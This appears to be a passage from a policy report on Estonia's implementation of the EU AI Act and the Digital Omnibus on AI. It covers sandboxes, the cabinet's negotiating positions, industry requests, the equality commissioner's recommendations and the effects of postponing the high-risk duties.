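The Omnibus gave Estonia until 2 August 2027 to open a national sandbox. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it also authorises the AI Office to run one at EU level, with priority access for SMEs, start-ups and small mid-caps. The Commission proposed the EU sandbox for systems that the AI Office supervises, so a start-up that builds its tool on another company's model would probably need a national sandbox.

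As far as public sources show, by early December 2026 Estonia had not named an operator for its sandbox, set aside a budget or started a pilot. Companies can get help elsewhere, such as from AI & Robotics Estonia, a publicly funded hub that has helped manufacturers try out AI. But such a hub cannot protect companies from fines or issue an exit report that regulators must consider, because only a competent authority under the AI Act can do so.

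In the positions it approved on 12 February 2026, the government called sandboxes and testing in real conditions important, but said that EU rules must not over-regulate them, hinder innovation or put fundamental rights at risk (Riigikantselei, *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)*, 2026). It would support a sandbox at the AI Office if that offered something national ones did not, such as testing systems that work across borders, and did not duplicate them. Estonia has no sandbox of its own, so an EU sandbox might be the first one available to an Estonian company whose product qualified.

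In its March 2026 position paper, the Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL, 2026) asks Estonia to create testing and regulatory sandboxes where companies can try new AI systems under controlled conditions before using them widely. It also asks for common interpretations of the rules, guidance, self-assessment tools and advice from the state. The association wants Estonia to become Europe's preferred place to develop and test AI.

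That ambition is hard to achieve in the time available. Other countries face the same deadline, and those that already have authorities can start recruiting participants first. ITL does not say who should run an Estonian sandbox or what it should cost, and neither has been decided. The operator will need engineers as well as lawyers, and Article 57 requires the state to give it enough resources.

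A joint sandbox with Latvia or Lithuania would let Estonia share the cost of specialists whom a small country would struggle to keep busy on its own. An Estonian authority would still have to join the sandbox.

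## What the government, officials and industry have asked for

As far as public sources show, the ministry had held no public consultation on the implementing act by early December 2026. Officials and industry have mostly commented on the AI Act itself. The European Commission gave them reason to on 19 November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI alongside a second bill on data protection, data sharing and cyber incidents.

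### How Estonia formed its position

The government must send parliament its position on an EU proposal that would require changes to Estonian statutes or have a substantial economic or social effect. The State Chancellery (Riigikantselei), which prepares cabinet business, cited both grounds in its assignment of 28 November, *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025). It put the ministry in charge, told it to involve the main interest groups, and asked ten other ministries for comments by 18 December. It scheduled the draft for 7 January in the coordination council, where ministries discuss EU business, and for 15 January in cabinet.

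The ministry wrote to ITL, the IT and telecoms association, on the day of the assignment, and ITL replied three weeks later. In *Arvamus EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamispaketi kohta* (2025), ITL supported the aim of simplifying long and complicated laws. It called its views preliminary because it needed more time for such a large package. Together, the two bills would have amended or repealed 13 EU laws.

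The cabinet approved Estonia's positions on 12 February 2026, four weeks later than planned, and the Government Office (Riigikantselei) sent them to parliament (the Riigikogu) the same day. In EU negotiations, the government must follow parliament's opinion or explain why it did not. The cabinet updated its view of the AI bill on 4 June, shortly before EU telecoms ministers met. The next day, ministry adviser Sandra Kaljumäe briefed parliament's EU Affairs Committee, according to the committee's minutes (*ELAK protokoll nr 166*, 2026).

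### More time and lower costs

The cabinet's first priority was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, and it wanted the EU to settle this before the rest of the package. It argued that the Commission needed more time to produce standards and guidance, and that companies and public bodies would then need time to adapt.

It also asked for fixed dates. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were ready, or by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under that proposal, a company could not have known far in advance when it would have to comply.

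Estonia asked for fixed dates in the law and for the EU to pass the AI bill before the data bill, and it got both. At the start of July 2026, the data bill still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The firm also lists wider exemptions for small mid-caps, which Estonia had supported, among the adopted law's main changes.

The cabinet's call for thorough impact assessments had less effect. The Commission did not carry one out for the AI bill because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. It instead published a staff working document, and estimated that the bill could save businesses, public administrations and the public €297 million to €433 million across the EU. Estonia's share of those savings would be less than €1 million if it matched the country's share of the EU economy, roughly 0.2%.

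The Commission's reasoning is fair for the bill's procedural changes but hard to accept for the postponement, which affects everyone assessed by a recruitment or credit scoring system in the meantime. The Commission could have compared a shorter delay, or one that covered only some of the duties.

### Supervision, sensitive data and machinery

The cabinet accepted that the AI Office should supervise general-purpose models and the AI in very large platforms and search engines, but wanted to limit that role to cross-border and systemic risks that a member state could not handle alone. It wanted national supervisors to keep whatever work they could reasonably do themselves.

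The adopted law instead bases the AI Office's authority over a system, with some exceptions, on who built it or which platform it is part of, however local the risk. Estonia's point was reasonable, because an Estonian regulator would probably notice sooner than one in Brussels if a chatbot gave people bad advice about Estonian benefits. But when the cabinet defended the powers of a national supervisor in February 2026, it had not appointed one.

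The cabinet gave only conditional support to wider use of sensitive data for detecting bias. For example, a developer needs data on applicants' ethnicity to check whether a recruitment tool scores those from an ethnic minority lower, but the GDPR normally bars developers from processing such data. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Commission proposed extending this exception to developers and deployers of all AI systems and models.

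Estonia wanted privacy safeguards and a justification for each use, so that processing sensitive data would not become the default. It also insisted that the new clause should not count as a separate legal basis, so a company would still need one of the GDPR's ordinary grounds, such as consent or legitimate interest. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the adopted law extends the GDPR legal basis for certain kinds of bias detection. If so, the clause is closer to the separate legal basis that Estonia opposed.

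The February positions did not cover the Commission's proposal to drop a registration duty. Under the original AI Act, a company may conclude that a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or procedural task, but the company must still register the system in an EU database. The final law seems to have kept this duty in a changed form, judging by the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). This is useful for Estonia because, until it has a supervisor, a register entry may be the only public sign that a company has decided the high-risk rules do not apply to its product.

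Machinery was another point of disagreement in the negotiations. The Commission's bill would have amended the AI Act and an aviation safety regulation, but the final law also amends the Machinery Regulation, as its full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) shows. The cabinet supported the compromise as a whole in Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad Euroopa Liidu transpordi, telekommunikatsiooni ja energeetika nõukogu (telekommunikatsiooniministrite) 9. juuni* (2026). But it would have preferred to keep machinery entirely within the AI Act, because it feared that separate rules for each sector would fragment the law and endanger common EU standards. A company that sells similar vision software for sawmill robots and medical scanners may now have to follow two sets of AI requirements.

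### What ITL wants Estonia to do

While the government was asking for changes to the AI Act, ITL's March 2026 paper dealt with how Estonia should apply it. The association wants Estonia's implementation to be among the most practical and business-friendly in Europe, and wants the country to turn clear regulation into a competitive advantage. To that end, it asks for guidance, self-assessment tools and advice from the state.

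ITL supports requirements that are proportionate to the risk and does not ask Estonia to leave the rules unenforced. It says that trust in AI depends on a clear legal framework. It also wants a permanent arrangement for the state, researchers and companies to set priorities and deal with obstacles to using AI.

ITL also expects the state to be a demanding customer. It wants every public body to consider whether AI could help before starting a digitalisation project. If the government agreed, public bodies would probably end up with more systems that count as high-risk, and a supervisor would have more to check. Estonia has no supervisor, a fact ITL's paper does not mention.

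Some of the help that ITL wants already exists, though much of it is for public bodies. The ministry's AI action plan for 2025–2026 includes risk and conformity assessments for them. The ministry has also published *Algoritmilise kallutatuse riskihalduse juhend* (2025), a 73-page guide to managing the risk of algorithmic bias. It was written by Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues at Cybernetica, the company that later criticised the agent code bill.

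Companies can also use the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which collects guidelines and other resources on one website. When it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission said it was preparing further guidelines, including some on how to tell whether a system is high-risk and how to report serious incidents. An Estonian company that follows such guidance will have a good argument if a regulator questions its product.

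### Calls for stronger protection

The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner wants Estonia to go further than the AI Act. The commissioner's policy recommendations, *Poliitikasoovitused*, were in a public document register by April 2026. They came from EquiTech, an EU-funded project on discrimination by automated systems in the public sector. The ministry, which would have to act on the recommendations, helped develop them as a partner in the project, along with Tallinn University of Technology and Lithuania's equal opportunities ombudsperson.

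The equality commissioner argues mainly that AI can discriminate even when the law does not class it as high-risk, and therefore recommends that the state consider risk management duties for other systems too. Before introducing a system that could significantly affect people's rights or access to services, a public body would have to assess its likely effects. If someone suspected discrimination, the system's owner would have to prove that none had occurred.

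That last proposal would help people who cannot see how a system assessed them. EU equality law already partly shifts the burden of proof, but usually only after the complainant shows facts that suggest discrimination. Rejected applicants who were ranked by software rarely have such facts.

The AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the development, sale or use of AI systems, so a broad new Estonian duty for private developers could conflict with it. Estonia probably has more freedom to set conditions on its own public bodies' procurement and decision-making. Article 2 also allows national laws that give workers more protection when their employers use AI.

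The commissioner also asks for wider powers and more money. People often face discrimination on several grounds at once, for example as older women from an ethnic minority, and if several authorities each handle part of the case, the victim may get no help from any of them. Although the heading of this recommendation calls for wider powers, in the text the commissioner only asks the state to define each authority's role and then assess whether the division of powers needs to change.

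These requests and the government's position on the Omnibus overlap on Article 77. The cabinet supported sending rights bodies' requests for documents through the market surveillance authority, provided that the bodies kept their own powers. This would spare companies from submitting the same documents repeatedly. The commissioner wants the details settled, including how to get timely information about risks and breaches, and suggests that a separate law may be needed for data exchange and joint inspections. The implementing act would be a natural place for those rules.

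The Estonian Actors' Union objected to the data bill. In *Eesti Näitlejate Liidu täpsustavad seisukohad Euroopa Komisjoni digitaalse omnibus’i ettepanekutele* (2026), it opposed letting developers train AI on personal data without consent and said that "legitimate interest", the legal ground they would rely on, was too broad. The union sent this to the ministry a month after the cabinet had approved Estonia's positions. Actors have a stake in the issue because their faces and voices are personal data and they earn their living with them.

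The cabinet also opposed a special clause on AI in the GDPR, but for a different reason. It wanted the regulation to stay technology-neutral and to keep every existing legal basis available to developers. One of these is legitimate interest, which does not require consent, so the cabinet's approach would not give the actors the consent requirement they want.

### Whether delay gives companies clarity

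The cabinet justified postponement on grounds of legal certainty. Without standards, a company preparing for the original August 2026 deadline would have had to guess what the standards would require and might have had to redo the work later. That is a good argument for delaying the high-risk duties, which depend heavily on technical detail.

Postponement does less to solve Estonia's own problem, the late appointment of national authorities. The EU gave this as a reason for postponement, but the Estonian cabinet cited only standards and guidance. European standards bodies will finish their work whatever Estonia does, but Estonian start-ups will not know which agency will inspect them until Estonia decides, which only it can do.

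Much of the harm from the delay falls on the people these systems assess. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of a biased ranking tool in early 2027 can still rely on equality and data protection law. But the tool's developer will not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, which would have made the bias easier to prevent and prove.

ITL and the equality commissioner would probably disagree about extra national duties, since ITL wants to avoid unnecessary burdens on companies. But both need the implementing act, ITL to get the official advice it wants and the commissioner to get access to developers' documents.
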